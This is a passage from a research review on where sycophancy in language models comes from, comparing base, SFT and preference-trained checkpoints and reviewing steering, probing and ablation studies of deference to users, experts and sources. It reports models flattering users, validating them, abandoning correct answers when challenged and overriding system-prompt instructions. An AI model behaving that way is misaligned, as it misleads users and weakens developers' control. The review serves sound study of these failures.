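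- ELEPHANT asks for personal advice. Another language model judges whether the answer validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the situation.

| Test | Model | Base | SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
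| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Each SFT score is at least 92% of the corresponding score after preference training. After preference training, four scores rose by an average of 4.2 percentage points, four fell and one stayed the same. This fits the theory of Shapira and colleagues, in which preference training can increase or decrease sycophancy. In their experiments, whether the rewards favoured agreement predicted whether sycophancy rose or fell.

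The base models' scores depend heavily on the test. On SycEval, every base model was more sycophantic than its SFT checkpoint. On the opinion test, the base models already agreed with users more often than chance, and later training made them agree more often. The base models scored lowest on ELEPHANT, where SFT generally brought the largest increase.

Olmo 3's biggest increase on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came from its final stage of reinforcement learning, after preference training. The language model that grades general chat in that stage may give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. Rewards for verifiable answers seem an unlikely source of the increase, but Yang and colleagues didn't separate the effects of the two.

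The models seem to have learned to reassure users mainly during SFT, but they already accepted users' assumptions before post-training. On ELEPHANT's general advice questions, the base models validated the user's feelings in 22–30% of their answers, not far above the 19% for answers written by people. After SFT, the figure was 65–84%. The base models accepted the user's framing in 80–86% of answers, compared with 63% for people.

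The averages also understate the effect of preference training, which may change the form of sycophancy considerably even if it changes the total amount little. ELEPHANT includes Reddit posts where the poster asked whether they had behaved badly and other users decided that they had. On these posts, DPO made Olmo 3 avoid direct guidance in 84% of answers, up from 66%, and accept the poster's framing in 71%, down from 88%. Tülu 3 avoided direct guidance in 83% of answers after DPO, up from 67%. The ELEPHANT average in the table includes none of these measures.

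### Tracing sycophancy to the training data

To investigate why SFT matters so much, Yang and colleagues looked for sycophancy in the training data. They took 450 questions from the opinion test and recorded the model's activation at the letter of each possible answer. The average difference between the letter that agrees with the user and the one that doesn't gave a unit direction $\hat v$. They then gave a training example $x$ the score

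$$s(x) = (\bar a(x) - \mu)\cdot \hat v$$

where $\bar a(x)$ is the average activation over the example's text and $\mu$ is the average over all the training data sampled. A positive score means that the example activates the direction more than the average example does.

Pretraining text scored below average in all three families. SFT and preference data had the same average score in SmolLM3 (0.025). Preference data scored slightly higher in Olmo 3 (0.066, against 0.052 for SFT) and lower in Tülu 3 (0.001, against 0.014). However, counting repeats, SFT used 43 times as many examples as preference training in SmolLM3, 17 times as many in Olmo 3 and 7 times as many in Tülu 3. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues conclude that models probably get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

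However, the direction may not measure sycophancy. The highest-scoring dataset for Olmo 3 consists of school mathematics problems about named people, such as a farmer who weighs his cattle to check a news report. For SmolLM3, it is a set of summaries, including one in which Michael is pleased with a project's progress. Neither dataset contains flattery, but Yang and colleagues point out that high-scoring text tends to contain cheerful words and named individuals.

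The steering results also leave it unclear whether the direction represents agreeing with the user or just saying yes. Adding the direction raised the sycophancy of SmolLM3's answers to 20 open-ended prompts from 23.0 to 49.5 on a 100-point scale, and Tülu 3's from 21.5 to 41.8. Olmo 3's score barely changed with steering at the layer used to score the data, but rose by 7 points with steering at a different layer. Random directions of the same size had little effect on average. But on the two-option questions, strong steering made models more likely to choose "Agree" even when the user disagreed with the statement. All 20 open-ended prompts invite the model to say yes, so a direction for saying yes would also raise the sycophancy scores.

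Comparing SFT with DPO by volume of data is also somewhat unfair to SFT, because DPO learns from the difference between the two answers in a pair. In all three families, the preferred answers scored 0.020 to 0.025 higher on average than the rejected ones. Preference training therefore consistently favours the direction, and may do so more efficiently than the number of examples suggests.

This preference may not come from people. Yang and colleagues scored about 1,000 pairs of Reddit replies that people had voted on, and the more popular reply scored higher in only about 52% of pairs.

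The most important limitation is that language models wrote much of the SFT data. Those models had usually been through preference training, and may have passed on sycophancy they acquired there. A model can clearly become sycophantic without its own preference training, but another model's preference training could still be the original cause. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but can't test it, because the developers of those models don't fully disclose how they trained them.

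### Recognising that someone is listening

Post-training also turns a base model that continues text into an assistant that replies to someone. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues investigated whether this change helps explain sycophancy. They borrowed the term "addressivity" from the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin, who used it to mean being directed at someone.

The researchers studied three cues that a text has an addressee: the chat template, the surrounding context (such as an instruction to respond to the user instead of continuing the text), and the pronoun. "I think the answer is A" gives the opinion of the person the model is talking to, while "My friend thinks the answer is A" gives someone else's. For each cue, they ran prompts that differed mainly in that cue and used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find the feature whose activity changed most. They did this in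 the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but looked for template features only in the post-trained versions.

To find out whether the features help a model recognise an addressee, the researchers removed each feature's direction from the weights, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. They then gave the model a chat among four people and asked who the next message was for. The edit reduced accuracy in most cases, in both base and post-trained models. Before the edit, the two kinds of model were about equally accurate, so base models can already recognise whom a message is for.

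Steering with these features affected sycophancy much more reliably after post-training. The table shows how many comparisons had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 of 32 | 58 of 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 32 | 54 of 60 |

In post-trained Gemma, for example, adding the context feature raised the share of correct answers that the model abandoned when challenged from 75% to 85%. Adding the opposite feature lowered it to 74%. In the base model, adding the context feature slightly lowered the share, from 58% to 56%. (The total of 60 for Llama counts ten results twice, because its template and pronoun cues led to the same feature.)

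Part of this contrast could come from the strength of the steering. Sun and colleagues chose each strength by trying several on a small sample, and they mostly chose lower ones for the base models. In Gemma, for example, the multiplier was 70 for the post-trained model and 7 for the base model. But strength can't easily explain the result for the pronoun feature, which they added to the same layer of both models, with a multiplier of 5 after post-training and 7 before. Adding it made validation on the Reddit posts about 11 percentage points more frequent in the post-trained model but made almost no difference in the base model.

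Steering also affected Llama's base model. The feature opposed to context reduced the share of abandoned answers from 48% to 29%, but the one opposed to pronouns increased it to 58%, the reverse of the expected effect. These features can change a base model's answers without being consistently connected to agreement.

A second experiment added the same feature, taken from the base model, to both the base and post-trained versions. Sun and colleagues used prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was right. Adding the context feature made post-trained Gemma say yes 36 percentage points more often, compared with 3 points for the base model. Neither version of Llama said yes much more often, but the feature clearly raised the score for "yes" relative to "no" only in the post-trained version.

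This is good evidence for the middle view, but it doesn't show why recognising an addressee becomes connected to sycophancy. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model learns to satisfy whoever it is addressing because post-training rewards it for following instructions and meeting preferences.

They also tested whether the connection depends on a particular addressee. They post-trained the 2B and 9B base versions of Gemma 2 with "John" in place of "user" in the chat template, then tested the models with "John" and five other names. If sycophancy were tied to the addressee from training, the models should have been more sycophantic towards John.

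The 9B model was about as sycophantic toward John as toward other people. It abandoned about 55% of its correct answers when John challenged it, and 54% on average when someone else did. Its validation scores on the Reddit posts were also the same for John and for the others. In its later layers, the 2B model paid less attention to John's name than to the other names, but this made little difference to its sycophancy.

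A model might generalise from one name to another simply because the rest of the chat template is familiar. The experiment therefore gives weaker support to the claim that recognising an addressee causes sycophancy than to the claim that the addressee's identity matters little. Testing the causal claim would require training on similar helpful text that isn't addressed to anyone.

The results of the same experiment agree with Yang and colleagues' finding about SFT. The 9B model's validation rate on the Reddit posts was 4 percentage points above the human rate before post-training, 45 points above after SFT and 49 points above after DPO. But SFT barely changed how often the model abandoned correct answers (58% in the base model and 59% after SFT).

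### What a base model's score means

The two papers seem to disagree about base models. Yang and colleagues found that base models abandon correct answers more often than their SFT checkpoints do, while Sun and colleagues found that post-trained models are generally more sycophantic. The difference remains even for the three checkpoints that appear in both papers:

| Checkpoint | Correct answers abandoned, Yang and colleagues | Correct answers abandoned, Sun and colleagues |
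|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 59.0% | 47.8% |
| Tülu 3 SFT | 50.9% | 59.7% |
| Tülu 3 DPO | 45.1% | 37.9% |

The weights are the same, so the tests must account for the difference. They used different questions, but their prompts also differed in ways that matter more for a base model. Half of the SycEval rebuttals come before the question, as a note that gives a wrong answer. A model that repeats the note isn't giving in to a challenge. In the other half, the prompt contains the base model's first answer, then the rebuttal, then the label "Revised Answer:". Text that follows such a label usually contains a changed answer, so a good text predictor should change the answer.

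Sun and colleagues gave base models an introduction describing a helpful and honest assistant, followed by three sample exchanges. They challenged each model's answers only by expressing doubt and asking whether it was sure, so the model had no suggested alternative to copy.

A model that is unsure of its answers will change some of them even without pressure from the user. As a rough benchmark, suppose a model answered each question a second time, independently of its first answer and with the same accuracy. Llama's base model got 51.9% of the questions right at first, so it would get 48.1% of those wrong the second time. The actual figure was 47.8%. The benchmark overstates the effect of chance, because a model is more likely to get an easy question right twice, but the close match means the base model's score may have little to do with the user. For Llama's Instruct model, the benchmark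 is 39.7% and the actual figure is 72.1%, which is hard to explain without the user's challenge.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the results. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model lines and measured how far a claim moved a model's answer separately from how firmly the model had held that answer. Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt, including claims from different kinds of source. Giving up an answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained checkpoint. SycEval mixes these two behaviours, so a base model can get a high score mainly by deferring to claims.

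Gemma 2's base models don't fit this account neatly. In Sun and colleagues' test, the 9B version abandoned 58% of its correct answers, well above the rough benchmark of 31%, but the 2B version abandoned only 2%. The larger model may have been better at imitating the assistant in the prompt, including an assistant's tendency to back down. If so, a base model could already be able to back down without doing so in most texts, as the selection view predicts.

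The opinion test is also ambiguous because a base model may read an item as a questionnaire about the speaker and predict the speaker's own answer. In one item, a researcher called Mark introduces himself, disagrees with a claim about his field and then asks whether the reader agrees with it. The text ends with "Answer:". If the model is predicting Mark's answer, agreement of about 72% would reflect how consistent it expects a speaker to be. OpenAI's davinci scored close to 50% on prompts that labelled the reply as an assistant's, as this explanation would predict, though the models differ in many other ways.

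Base models also often fail to answer. On ELEPHANT, only 15–48% of their responses were coherent and relevant, depending on the model and the set of questions. Counting only those responses raised Olmo 3's validation rate on advice questions from 26% to 47%. The higher figure is probably a fairer estimate of how often the base model validates the user when it answers, but the filter may keep mostly questions that resemble advice columns, where reassurance is common.

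In another part of ELEPHANT, models could give only a verdict on whether the person who wrote a Reddit post was at fault. On posts where the community had blamed the poster, SmolLM3's base model sided with the poster 0.2% of the time and Olmo 3's did so 99.7% of the time. Yang and colleagues explain that each model gave nearly the same verdict whatever the post said, so these rates are not good measures of sycophancy.

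There is fairly strong evidence that base models defer to claims and accept users' assumptions, but much weaker evidence that they reassure users or give in to pressure. The weaker evidence also depends on how well the prompt gets the models to act as an assistant.

### How a user's opinion changes the answer inside the network

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined where in the network a user's opinion takes effect. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, each preceded by an incorrect suggestion from the user, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1%.

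Three of the seven models (OPT, Falcon and Pythia) appear to be base models, since Wang and colleagues list them without an instruction-tuned label. Each followed the user's opinion at least 46.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that base models defer to claims in the prompt. These three models may not have overridden information they had, because following the user's opinion is reasonable when a model lacks the answer.

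For the internal analysis, Wang and colleagues used the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They converted the activation at each layer into scores $l$ for the four answers, as if the network ended there, and rescaled the scores:

$$\mathrm{DS}(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min}}$$

The answer the model scores highest at that layer gets 1 and the one it scores lowest gets 0. If the scores for A, B, C and D were 2, 5, 1 and 3, B would get 1 and D would get 0.5.

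In Llama's first ten layers, neither the correct answer nor the user's was clearly ahead, whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. The two conditions separated around layers 16 to 19 of 32, as the model moved towards the correct answer without the opinion and towards the user's answer with it. The user's answer became dominant at about layer 19. With the opinion in the prompt, the correct answer never gained a strong lead, so the opinion seems to have influenced the decision while it was forming instead of reversing one already made, although the paper describes this as overriding learned knowledge.

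Wang and colleagues tried to confirm that Llama's decision changes at layer 19 by swapping activations between prompts. Replacing an activation from the opinion prompt with one from the plain prompt reduced the model's agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse swap made it agree 47% of the time. However, they swapped activations at layer 32, the last layer, where the model has already done almost all its work. An activation there mostly contains the answer, so moving it to another prompt moves the answer too. The results therefore can't confirm that the change happens at layer 19.

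They also compared first-person with third-person opinions. All seven models agreed more with opinions introduced by "I believe" than by "they believe", by 13.6% on average. Sun and colleagues would expect this of a post-trained model, since only the first version gives the user's view. But if OPT, Falcon and Pythia are base models, some connection between first-person opinions and agreement must form in pretraining. The third-person prompts also introduced the speaker differently, which may account for part of the gap.

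Models may give way after a challenge through a different mechanism. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where a model answers correctly, then changes its answer when the user expresses doubt. A probe on the residual stream of Gemma 3 4B detected these cases with 99.6% accuracy, but steering the stream along the probe's direction was unreliable.

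Steering worked better through a small number of attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. It increased accuracy after the challenge from 42.6% to 53.6% in Gemma 3 and from 37.2% to 49.3% in Llama 3.2 3B. The most influential heads attended especially to the user's expressions of doubt. Their directions overlapped little with the truthfulness directions other researchers had found, so a model may give way while still representing what is true. Genadi and colleagues studied only finished assistants, so their results don't show whether the heads already responded to doubt before post-training or learned to during it.

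### Different forms of sycophancy

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes between agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. It counts agreement as sycophantic only when the model answers a neutral version of the question correctly, which excludes cases where the model didn't know the answer. The paper reports that models represent sycophantic agreement and praise separately enough that researchers can change either one without changing the other. If sycophancy has several mechanisms, they may appear at different stages of training.

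Models can also praise users when there is no claim to agree with. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of something the user has produced. A model that calls a weak poem brilliant hasn't changed its position on any question, so tests such as SycEval would miss the exaggeration. An explanation of why models defer to false claims may not apply to this behaviour.

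Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by apparent motive. They gave a Gemma 2 model 948 situations involving social pressure, each in four versions. Three versions instructed the model to seek harmony, to win approval through flattery, or to avoid conflict, and the fourth was neutral. A linear probe on the model's activations identified the version perfectly from layer 14 onwards, while a language model that saw only the answers identified it 57.8% of the time.

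The probes could have achieved perfect separation by picking up traces of the different words in the instructions. Jain and colleagues therefore removed the instructions and used situations that invite each kind of agreement. Probes still classified 96.7% of cases correctly, though they may have learned to recognise the situation instead of a motive. Probes trained on one version of the experiment worked poorly on the other until a constant offset between the two sets of activations was removed, which raised their accuracy to 81.7% at one layer.

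The causal evidence is also mixed. Adding each mode's main directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the instructions' effect for flattery, 86% for harmony and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing those directions from a run with the instructions changed the output less than 7% as much as removing the whole layer did. The directions are enough to produce much of the behaviour, but the model can evidently produce it in other ways.

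All three modes also shared a dominant direction, and the differences between them were smaller. A single direction for sycophancy, such as the persona vector that Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed through pretraining, may mostly capture what the modes share. That direction could therefore exist early in pretraining even if a particular form of sycophancy, such as backing down when challenged, developed only in post-training.

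## Whether models represent authority as people do

A wrong claim can also come from a source other than the user, such as a doctor, a reference work or an employer. If models learned deference from human writing, they should defer to these sources roughly as people do. If post-training instead taught them to accept whatever a prompt presents as reliable, their deference might depend on the prompt's wording or format.

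### Obedience in people and simulated people

In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran experiments in which an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined data from 21 versions of the experiment. Of the 740 participants, 43.6% continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Obedience depended on how legitimate and directive the experimenter was, and on how close the participant was to the experimenter and to the person receiving the shocks.

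A model with a humanlike concept of deference would comply more with speakers of higher perceived standing. The concept should also apply across settings, so a representation found with medical questions would affect how the model treats a lawyer or an encyclopedia.

Obedience in the strict sense requires more than trust. According to *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, it involves complying with a legitimate authority despite feeling conflict over a demand that seems immoral. Most experiments on language models test only whether a model accepts a wrong answer to a quiz question, where no values are at stake.

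Some researchers have had models simulate Milgram's participants. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), 75 of 100 simulated participants continued to the end, compared with 26 of 40 people in one of Milgram's experiments. The model's training data may have included descriptions of the experiment, a problem the researchers tried to address by writing a new scenario. In *Assessing Social Alignment* (2024), GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 disobeyed the experimenter more when their prompts described a very agreeable person. Perhaps the word "agreeable" led the models to write characters who were kind to the victim. In both studies, the ability to write an obedient character doesn't necessarily mean the model itself defers to anyone.

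### Rank and reliability

Models respond to rank. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, followed by a hint such as "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B". On one set of medical questions, a small DeepSeek-R1 model scored 54.3% without a hint. A wrong hint lowered its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when it came from a first-year medical student, 9.3 from a chief resident, and 35.6 from a board-certified physician.

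*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) found a similar gradient in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that a user's claimed expertise made little difference, so it may matter whether the expert is the user or a third party.

However, a model could produce this gradient without any concept of status if it had only learned how often different people are right. Suppose a source gives the correct answer with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of three wrong options at random. If the source endorses option X when the model favours option A, the odds of X against A become

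$$\frac{P(X \mid \text{hint})}{P(A \mid \text{hint})} = \frac{P(X)}{P(A)} \cdot \frac{3r}{1-r}$$

In an invented example, the model initially gives A a probability of 80% and X 10%. If a physician who is right 90% of the time suggests X, the odds of X over A rise from 1/8 to 27/8, and the model should switch to X. If a student who is right half the time suggests X, the odds rise only to 3/8, and the model should keep A.

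People also defer to status that is irrelevant to the question. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) cites a 1972 experiment by Berger and colleagues in which military rank influenced people's judgements on a perceptual task. Mammen, Joswin and their colleagues used only ranks relevant to the question, so their results can't separate respect for status from an estimate of reliability. A better test would check whether a general's opinion on a chemistry question sways a model more than a corporal's.

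Experiments on group pressure also suggest that models weigh evidence. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, had six recent models fill in a missing word, then told them that other participants had all chosen a different word. When the model sometimes chose that word on its own, being told that ten participants had chosen it made the model choose it 49 percentage points more often. When the word had a very different meaning, the participants' answers had no effect. In Solomon Asch's original experiments, by contrast, people often agreed with a group that was plainly wrong about the length of a line.

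### Separating a source from a user

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) tested whether models treat a source's claim differently from a user's. They took trivia questions that a model answered correctly and added the note "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", where X was wrong. In seven of the eight models, all but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note changed between 45% and 88% of the correct answers.

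Models also complied more when the note sounded more authoritative. In all five open models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and a verified source changed the most, though two intermediate wordings didn't always fall in the expected order. Every note named the same wrong answer, so a tendency to repeat that answer can't explain the differences.

In most models, a user saying "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is [X]" changed fewer answers than the verified source did. OLMo 2 responded about equally to both.

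Kumar and Chopra then computed a source direction, the difference in mean activations between prompts with a wrong source and neutral prompts. They computed a user direction the same way and ablated each direction under both source and user prompts. As a control, they ablated an assistant direction, the difference between a model's activations when it acts as its default assistant and when it plays other characters. The table shows how compliance with the wrong answer changed, in percentage points.

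| Model | Direction removed | Source's claim | User's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 | user | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 | assistant | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| GPT-OSS | source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | user | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| GPT-OSS | assistant | +0.2 | +1.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 | source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 | user | 0.0 | −33.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 | assistant | −0.7 | +2.7 |
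| OLMo 2 | source | −65.9 | −46.5 |
| OLMo 2 | user | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| OLMo 2 | assistant | −70.1 | −6.5 |

In Qwen 3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing each direction mainly reduced compliance with the matching kind of claim. Removing the assistant direction did almost nothing, so the effects don't come from disrupting the assistant character in general.

The separation is only partial in Olmo 3.1, where removing the source direction reduced compliance with users about as much as removing the user direction did. In a related evaluation, this model accepted users' wrong claims only 35% of the time before any intervention, so each removal may have eliminated nearly all of that compliance. In OLMo 2, removing the assistant direction reduced compliance with sources more than removing the source direction did, and Kumar and Chopra exclude this model from their causal claim. They didn't run this test on Gemma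 4, whose authority direction tracked whether an endorsement was present but didn't reliably control whether the model followed it.

Removing the source direction has a very different effect from removing the user direction, even though the two have cosines of 0.90 to 0.99. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a neutral prompt gives the activation (0, 0), a source's claim gives (10, 2) and a user's claim gives (10, −2). The first coordinate shows that someone has endorsed an answer, and the second shows who. The two directions have a cosine of 0.92. Ablating the user direction turns the source's (10, 2) into about (0.8, 3.8), which still marks the claim as a source's. Ablating the source direction turns it into (0, 0), as if nobody had endorsed anything. If later layers make the model follow a claim only when the second coordinate is well away from zero, each ablation stops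 compliance with one speaker and leaves the other's influence intact.

Kumar and Chopra suggest a similar explanation but say that they haven't isolated the shared part. They did isolate the difference. Let $s$ and $u$ be the average shifts from neutral that the source's and user's words produce, and let $m$ be the average of the two. They computed

$$d = (s-u) - \mathrm{proj}_m(s-u)$$

which removes from the difference whatever lies along $m$. In the example, $d$ is (0, 4), and only the coordinate that identifies the speaker remains. Pushing activations from source towards user along this direction removed 55–61% of the gap in compliance between the two in Qwen 3.5, GPT-OSS and Olmo 3.1. Pushing the other way made the models more compliant with users. The effect held across three wordings and at several nearby layers.

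This is good evidence that the models distinguish the two cues, but the cues differ in certainty as well as in who is speaking, since "verified" sounds more certain than "pretty sure". Another wording matched the certainty but described one speaker as "a verified expert source" and the other only as "the user", so the direction could represent standing or verification instead of the kind of speaker. Comparing an unverified source with a verified user would help to tell these apart.

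### Whether authority has a single direction

To test whether deference carries across settings, Kumar and Chopra also built a more general authority direction. Let $\mu_N$, $\mu_C$ and $\mu_W$ be the average activations with no source, with a source endorsing the correct answer, and with a source endorsing a wrong one. The direction is

$$v_{\text{auth}} \propto (\mu_C-\mu_N)+(\mu_W-\mu_N)$$

Using both correct and wrong endorsements keeps the direction from representing wrongness. The direction still partly represents whether a prompt contains any endorsement, since the neutral prompts have none.

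Adding this direction to prompts without a source made four of the five open models switch to the wrong answer on 16–59% of questions. Removing the direction reduced Qwen 3.5's compliance with wrong sources from 42.7% to 5.2% on trivia and from 57.3% to 4.5% on questions about everyday physical tasks. The direction overlapped only slightly with measures of emotional tone, and its effect persisted when those measures were removed.

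Adding the direction also made some models more likely to give in to a user who kept asserting something false. The share of conversations in which the model eventually gave in rose from 39% to 91% for GPT-OSS and from 45% to 63% for Qwen 3.5, while the changes in the other models were small and uncertain. These results fit the idea of a shared endorsement signal with a smaller part that depends on the speaker. People's deference could well have the same structure, but so could a mechanism that only detects a suggested answer in the prompt.

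Mammen and colleagues took correct answers written in the style of a professor or a high-school student, with no job titles, and used the difference in activations between the two styles as a direction. Subtracting it made a model less susceptible to wrong hints from people with impressive titles. A direction learned from writing style can therefore affect how a model responds to claims of expertise, which would be surprising if deference depended only on particular words such as "verified".

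Joswin and colleagues, however, found no general authority direction and conclude that the signal depends on the question. For each question, they subtracted the model's activation without a hint from its activation with a physician's hint. Adding the resulting vector for the same question switched 63–82% of answers to the hinted option, but adding the average vector over all questions switched at most 7%, no more than a random vector did.

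The difference may come from where each team measured. Joswin and colleagues used the last token of the prompt, at a layer where the hinted answer had already overtaken the correct one. Each vector there probably contains the hinted letter, and averaging over questions with different letters would cancel it out. Kumar and Chopra took most of their directions from the words of the endorsement, and in Qwen 3.5 from layer 5, long before the model had to produce an answer.

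Joswin and colleagues also argue that a physician's hint erases the correct answer, because probes trained on prompts without hints could no longer detect it. But those probes may have learned to detect the answer the model was about to give rather than the correct one. In one example, Gemma reasoned correctly about a diabetic patient's urine but chose an option that contradicted its reasoning, so it evidently still had much of the relevant knowledge.

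### Status cues and instructions

Barkett's experiments suggest that some apparent deference is only instruction-following. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano rated the sentiment of film reviews, received each other's ratings and could then revise their own. In a pilot, Barkett gave the copies different credentials, such as a PhD and 18 years of experience. How often they moved towards each other's ratings differed by only 6 percentage points, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.23).

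In the full experiment, the prompt called one copy a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", and stated whose judgement took precedence. The junior copy then deferred in 59% of trials and the senior one in 24%. When the copies had equal status, they deferred in 44% and 43% of trials. Barkett concludes that the models respond to instructions about whom to follow rather than to the social cues people use.

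That reading is plausible for these models, but a pilot with a statistically insignificant result is weak evidence that credentials don't matter. The full experiment also changed the job titles and the instruction together, so the titles may account for some of the difference. Mammen and colleagues got large effects from job titles alone, without telling the model to give anyone's opinion more weight. The different tasks may explain the disagreement, since a physician knows far more medicine than a student, while a PhD is little help in judging whether a film review is positive.

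When Barkett paired GPT-4.1 nano with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, giving the weaker model the senior role didn't reverse the hierarchy, and both models deferred about 75% of the time. Barkett suggests that the models have some sense of their relative ability. A simpler explanation is that different models disagree more often or more widely than two copies of one model, which gives them more room to move towards each other.

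Conflicting instructions are a closer test of obedience. Developers are supposed to be able to overrule users by putting instructions in the system prompt. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six chat models system prompts that conflicted with the user's request. For example, the system prompt asked for at least ten sentences while the user asked for fewer than five. The models followed only the system prompt's instruction in an average of 10–46% of cases, depending on the model, although they followed 75–91% of the same instructions when there was no conflict.

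Social framings had a stronger influence than these formal roles. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes the framings: a request from a chief executive or an intern, advice from the journal *Nature* or a personal blog, and the opinion of a majority or a minority. Geng and colleagues infer that models learned these social structures in pretraining. The contrast supports this inference, because the division between system and user is a convention of chat training, while executives and interns appear throughout human writing. But post-training data also contain requests that mention bosses and journals, and raters may prefer answers that respect good sources.

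Researchers have not been able to turn this social deference into obedience to the system prompt. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) steered models with a direction based on the difference between social consensus and system–user conflicts. The models became more likely to follow whichever instruction they already favoured, whoever gave it. Random directions also increased compliance, so greater obedience after steering doesn't by itself show that a direction represents authority.

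### An axis from individuals to institutions

If models represent social standing more generally, this might show in how they represent different roles. In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models answer 240 questions in each of 75 roles, from a worried parent to a hospital administrator to the president of the World Bank. They divided the roles into five levels by the size of the group each role represents and the scope of its usual decisions. They then subtracted the average activations for the two lowest levels from those for the two highest.

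In Qwen 3 8B, this direction had a cosine of 0.97 with the main axis along which the roles differed, which accounted for 53% of the variation between them. The roles' average position along the direction rose with each level, including the middle one, which Qin and colleagues hadn't used to build the direction. The same order appeared in a larger Qwen model and two Llama models. It also held when every role came with identical text, so the models' choice of words can't fully explain it.

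Steering Llama 3.1 8B along the axis changed the scale of its advice. When asked about a mental health crisis, the model normally discussed poverty and research funding, but when steered towards individuals, it suggested talking to a friend or a school nurse. On 12 prompts that invited local answers, steering towards institutions raised its average score from 2.00 to 3.17 on a five-point scale.

People can easily recognise the axis, but it isn't an authority axis. A central bank governor has wider scope and more authority than a worried parent, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the two remain correlated. A test of authority would compare people with different standing but similar scope, such as a judge and a clerk in the same court. It would also need to show that moving a speaker along the axis changes how much the model trusts what they say.

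The axis also does not show where the representation came from, because all four models were instruction-tuned and Qin and colleagues report no results for the models' base versions.

### What a test in base models would need

Kumar and Chopra and Joswin and colleagues both tested only post-trained models, and no published study appears to have removed source and user directions from a base model. The closest behavioural evidence comes from *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026), which gave base and instruction-tuned models four-option questions along with wrong answers endorsed by invented academics.

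When two academics endorsed the wrong answer, the Llama 3.0 8B base model chose it 61–62% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version chose it 91–96% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72–81% for the base model and 90–91% for the instruction-tuned version. Both base models therefore followed the claims well above the 25% expected from guessing, which is consistent with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models defer to claims in the prompt. Post-training increased this tendency.

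But every source in this experiment was an expert, so the results can't show whether a source's standing affected the base models. Nguyen and colleagues measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the answer. In most models, the claim contributed a larger share when the model gave in than when it resisted. They take this as evidence that models respond more to assertive claims than to credentials. However, the claim included the words "as explained by renowned authority", so the claim and the credentials weren't fully separate.

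Group pressure gives the opposite result. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed base and instruction-tuned versions of four models a series of participants who all gave the same wrong answer. Instruction tuning made every model less likely to conform. Base models may conform more because they continue the pattern when, for example, five participants in a row have chosen B. Consistent with this, replacing the repeated answers with a short summary of what everyone had chosen reduced conformity.

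A base-model version of Kumar and Chopra's experiment would have to rule out such copying. It would need at least the following:

- The same plain prompt, with solved examples, for the base and post-trained models.
- Questions that each model answers correctly and confidently without a hint.
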